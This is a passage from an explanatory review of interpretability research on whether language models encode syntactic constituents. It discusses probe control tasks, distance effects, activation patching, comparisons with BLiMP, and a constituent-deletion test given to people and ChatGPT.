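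The chunking probe scored 79.0% on random labels by memorising them, so its 95.9% on the real task is weaker evidence than it seems that the hidden states encode chunks. Its selectivity, the real accuracy minus the control accuracy, is 16.9 points, compared with 59.9 for shared constituents. But the control task for shared constituents assigns a label to each pair of words, and there are far more pairs to memorise than single words. We can therefore infer little about what the hidden states contain from the difference in selectivity.

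Another precaution is to keep the probe small. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks on part-of-speech tagging, with similar accuracy. On the harder task of predicting dependency links, neural networks were more accurate, and changes to their design could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such a probe, often did not help. But a small probe can miss structure that the model stores in a more complicated form.

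*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks measure what they should. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the study, although another test had ranked the same probe best. Control tasks assume that hidden states cannot contain the random labels, so the probe must have learned them itself. But each label depends only on the word, which hidden states do identify, so a high control score may partly reflect information in the hidden states.

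The nonsense sentences test whether a probe infers structure from meaning. Someone who knows that dogs chase cats can guess which words belong together without knowing any syntax. Arps and colleagues replaced up to two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context, producing sentences such as *Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills, each Dutch publishing group*. When they replaced two thirds of the words in both training and test sentences, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points but stayed well above the controls.

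This is good evidence that the probe does not depend mainly on meaning. Arps and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining drop could mean that the probe still uses some meaning or that the replacements made some sentences ungrammatical. They also note that an earlier study found a larger drop with invented words. Those words were probably absent from the model's training data, so its hidden states would contain little information about their grammar or meaning.

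### Distant words and nested clauses

Position is a harder problem, because words that belong together are usually close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) studied the structural probe and an extended version, the Polar Probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. They trained both probes on hidden states from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 sentences generated to vary one factor at a time.

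Distance had a large effect on accuracy, which fell by about 40 percentage points when three words separated the subject from the verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*. Depth also mattered, and for the most deeply nested links in ordinary text, the probes did no better than distances between the raw hidden states, which require no training. The predictability of the words made little difference, which fits the finding that probes still work on nonsense.

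The probes failed even on simple sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*. They tended to link *moves* to *cat*, the nearest noun, as well as to *mouse*, and produced more wrong trees than correct ones. They made this mistake more often when both nouns were singular than when only the subject matched the verb in number.

It is unclear how much of this reflects the language models rather than the probes. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so a probe may learn to favour short links. Diego-Simón and colleagues also suggest that the models may encode syntax in a nonlinear form that a linear probe distorts, or may not encode it fully. Current language models usually choose the right verb form in such sentences, so a wrong link in the probe's tree is weak evidence of an error in the model. The probes still recovered links far better than the raw hidden states or a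 baseline based on word distance, so position does not explain all of their success.

### Small phrases first, larger structure later

A probe can also be applied to each layer to see where structure appears. *Derivational Probing* (2025) did this for BERT with 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. It distinguishes links inside a phrase, such as the subject, from the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. For each kind, let S(ℓ) be the share of correct links that a probe recovers using layers 0 to ℓ. The expected layer averages the layer numbers, weighted by how much each layer adds:

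expected layer = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / Σ [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)]

Suppose the share of correct links inside the subject rises from 0.4 to 0.8 at layer 1 and to 0.9 at layer 2. The expected layer is (1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 1.2. If the share for the main verb's links rises from 0.4 to 0.5 at layer 1 and to 0.9 at layer 2, the expected layer is 1.8.

In both sizes of BERT, the main verb's links had the highest expected layer in every type of sentence tested. This suggests that BERT builds small phrases first and then combines them. But the main verb is often farther from its dependents than words inside a phrase are from each other. Since probes do worse on distant words, the probe could account for some of the difference in expected layer.

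*Derivational Probing* also tested whether the layers at which the main verb's links appeared were related to BERT's accuracy on subject-verb agreement, using pairs like *The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid/avoids spicy dishes*. These layers differed between the pairs that BERT got right and those it got wrong. This is suggestive, but the smaller BERT got only 16 of 1,000 pairs wrong, and a correlation cannot show that the layers at which the links appeared caused the errors.

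Like the gap-based readout of Kim and colleagues, *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) does not require training a probe. It links each token to the earlier token with the most similar hidden state, which always gives a tree. It then takes all connected pieces of, say, four tokens and calculates the share made up of consecutive tokens. In a seven-token tree where each token is linked to the one before it, the share is 100%. If the other six tokens are all linked to the first, only one of the 20 pieces is made up of consecutive tokens, so the share is 5%.

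In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this share rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Shuffling the tokens lowered it, so it depends on natural word order, not just position. In checkpoints of OLMo2 7B, three-token groups became detectable earlier in training than larger ones.

Arps and colleagues' probes also worked best in the middle layers. But adjacent tokens need not form a constituent. A model that linked every token to the one before it would get the highest possible score without any grammar. StructLens therefore shows that models organise neighbouring tokens into local groups, but showing that these groups are phrases would require comparing them with a treebank.

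### Distinctions the probe was not trained to find

Another way to separate the probe from the model is to test for a distinction that is absent from the probe's training target. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, did this with 13 language models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained structural probes on ordinary text and then applied them to 1,000 sets of questions like these:

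- Bare: *What did she see him eat?*
- Infinitive: *What did she expect him to eat?*
- Finite: *What did she think he ate?*

In all three, a single dependency link joins *him* or *he* to the verb that follows, so a probe that only reproduced dependency distance would give the same distance each time. But in most layers of all 13 models, the two words were further apart in the infinitive than in the bare question, and closer together in the finite one. The differences were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared with a typical distance of 2 to 3.

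Chen and Chin relate this to phase theory, according to which speakers build sentences in stages and each completed stage, or phase, is largely closed to further operations. In their analysis, a phase boundary separates the two words in the infinitive. The finite clause has the same boundary, but a larger phase contains both words and draws them together. Chen and Chin present this as one possible explanation. Phase theory does not cover distances in a neural network, and it does not imply that the larger phase should outweigh the boundary. The result does support the view that the models represent a difference between clause types that dependency distance does not capture.

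Simpler explanations remain possible, because *to* separates the words in the infinitive and only the finite clause has a subject that agrees with a tensed verb. To rule these out, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another sentence. For example, they kept the words of *What did she expect him to eat?* the same but replaced the model's hidden state at *expect* with the one at *think* from the matching finite question.

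If the models track clause structure, this swap should bring *him* and *eat* closer and move *what* and *him* further apart. The reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in eight of the 13 models, and at least one of the two swaps produced both predicted changes in 11. Swapping verbs that take the same type of clause had no consistent effect. In one model, Qwen-3-4B, *him* and *eat* moved apart when they should have moved together, so its original result may have depended on surface features.

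Patching shows that information at one word affects how the model represents the relation between other words, which a probe alone cannot show. But Chen and Chin measured this effect with the same kind of probe, not through the model's predictions, so whether the model's behaviour relies on this structure remains open. Answering that would require showing that a similar edit changes which words the model predicts in the way the structure implies.

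### Whether decodable structure predicts behaviour

If models relied on the structure that probes find, models whose probes recover more accurate trees might also do better on grammatical tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of dependency probe on each model and compared the probes' accuracy with the model's accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

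They found no significant relation between probe accuracy and overall BLiMP score for any of the probes. For the structural probe, a ten-point higher share of correct links went with a BLiMP score only about 1.3 points higher (p = 0.12), and probe accuracy explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores. Among the 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relation, and only for two of the probes.

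Even that result may be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in meaning, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This probe should capture no syntactic information, but its accuracy was strongly related to scores on a BLiMP test of irregular word forms. With this many comparisons, one isolated relation is weak evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues ran a more direct test on individual sentences. For some of the hardest agreement and question pairs, they identified the link that matters for choosing between the two sentences, such as the one between subject and verb. They then checked whether the probe found that link when the model chose the right sentence and missed it when the model chose the wrong one. The two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time.

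Agarwal and colleagues conclude that targeted tests of behaviour remain the gold standard. That is reasonable for judging how well a model handles grammar, but minimal pairs do not show how it groups words. The study also does not show that models ignore syntax. Its probes test for dependency links, which omit many constituents, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that such probes often make errors on distant subjects. A model could use structure that a linear probe detects poorly. It is safer to conclude that a probe's accuracy should not be taken as evidence that the model uses the structure. The same applies to the grammaticality probes discussed earlier.

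### Which words people and models delete

Behaviour can provide evidence about grouping if the task requires choosing a span. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, gave people and language models a single example of an odd way of speaking, in which a man called John turns *She had an idea* into *She had*. They then asked what he would turn *We put some orders together* into. The instructions mentioned neither grammar nor deletion. The answer *We put together* deletes the constituent *some orders*, while *We put some* deletes *orders together*, which is not a constituent.

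Both groups deleted constituents more often than chance. On a set of simple English sentences, people deleted a constituent 93% of the time and ChatGPT (a 2023 version of GPT-3.5) 87%. On the Chinese versions, the figures were 97% for people and 43% for ChatGPT. Four other models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3, gave broadly similar results in a test with more varied constituents.

The deletions also depended on the type of constituent and the language. If a sentence ended in a phrase like *for the future*, people and ChatGPT tended to delete the whole phrase in English but only the noun phrase inside it in Chinese. Both the whole phrase and the noun phrase are constituents. Native Chinese speakers followed the English pattern when they did the task in English.

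Liu and colleagues then rebuilt whole trees by pairing each sentence with many different examples. Suppose 53% of the deletions from *John found the cat* are *the cat*, 44% are *found the cat* and 3% are *John found*. The tree (John (found (the cat))) accounts for 97% of these deletions, while ((John found) (the cat)) accounts for 56%. The CKY algorithm, also used in the automated constituency tests described earlier, finds the binary tree that accounts for the most deletions. The best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions by people and by ChatGPT and matched the treebank better than random trees did.

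A model could learn to delete constituents from the examples alone. The supplement to the published version, *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation* (2025), tests this with a GPT-2 network that had pretrained word vectors but no other language training. The network needed about 100 examples to delete constituents as often as ChatGPT did after one, and between 500 and 3,000 to do so as often as people did. The single example therefore can't explain the preference for constituents. The comparison shows that ChatGPT uses knowledge from its training, but not that this knowledge takes the form of a tree.

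A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) argued that a model could pick the most chunk-like string without representing the whole sentence as a tree, because constituents tend to be coherent in meaning and their words often occur together. Liu and colleagues had tried to limit the role of meaning with sentences such as *The obvious summer lies on the retrieval*. ChatGPT still deleted constituents more often than chance, but it often refused to answer. A reviewer of *Active Use of Latent Tree-structured Sentence Representation* thought the lower rate of constituents among the deleted strings showed that word-level cues and syntax were intertwined.

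Ambiguous sentences provide a further check on whether ChatGPT deletes strings because their meaning is coherent. In *The guy caught the rat with a scar*, the last five words form a sensible unit, but in *The guy caught the rat with a trap* they do not, because *with a trap* describes how the guy caught the rat. ChatGPT deleted such strings slightly more often when they were not a sensible unit, so coherent meaning can't fully explain its deletions. The result also suggests that the deletions do not show which structure ChatGPT would use to understand the sentence.

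ChatGPT might also have seen annotated trees in training and applied what it learned from them. Liu and colleagues told the reviewers that people's deletions fitted the trees rebuilt from ChatGPT's deletions better than the trees ChatGPT wrote when asked to parse. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT was explicitly parsing each sentence, though annotated text could still have influenced it.

The deletion test, unlike probes, supports the claim that the model uses constituent structure, because the model's answers follow constituent boundaries. Liu and colleagues describe this as active use during language processing. The same reviewer objected that guessing how John speaks is a task about language, not an ordinary use of it, so the result may not carry over to reading or writing. The test also doesn't examine hidden states, which ChatGPT's users cannot access. Researchers could combine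 the two approaches in an open model by editing the hidden states that a constituency probe reads and checking whether the model then deletes a different string.
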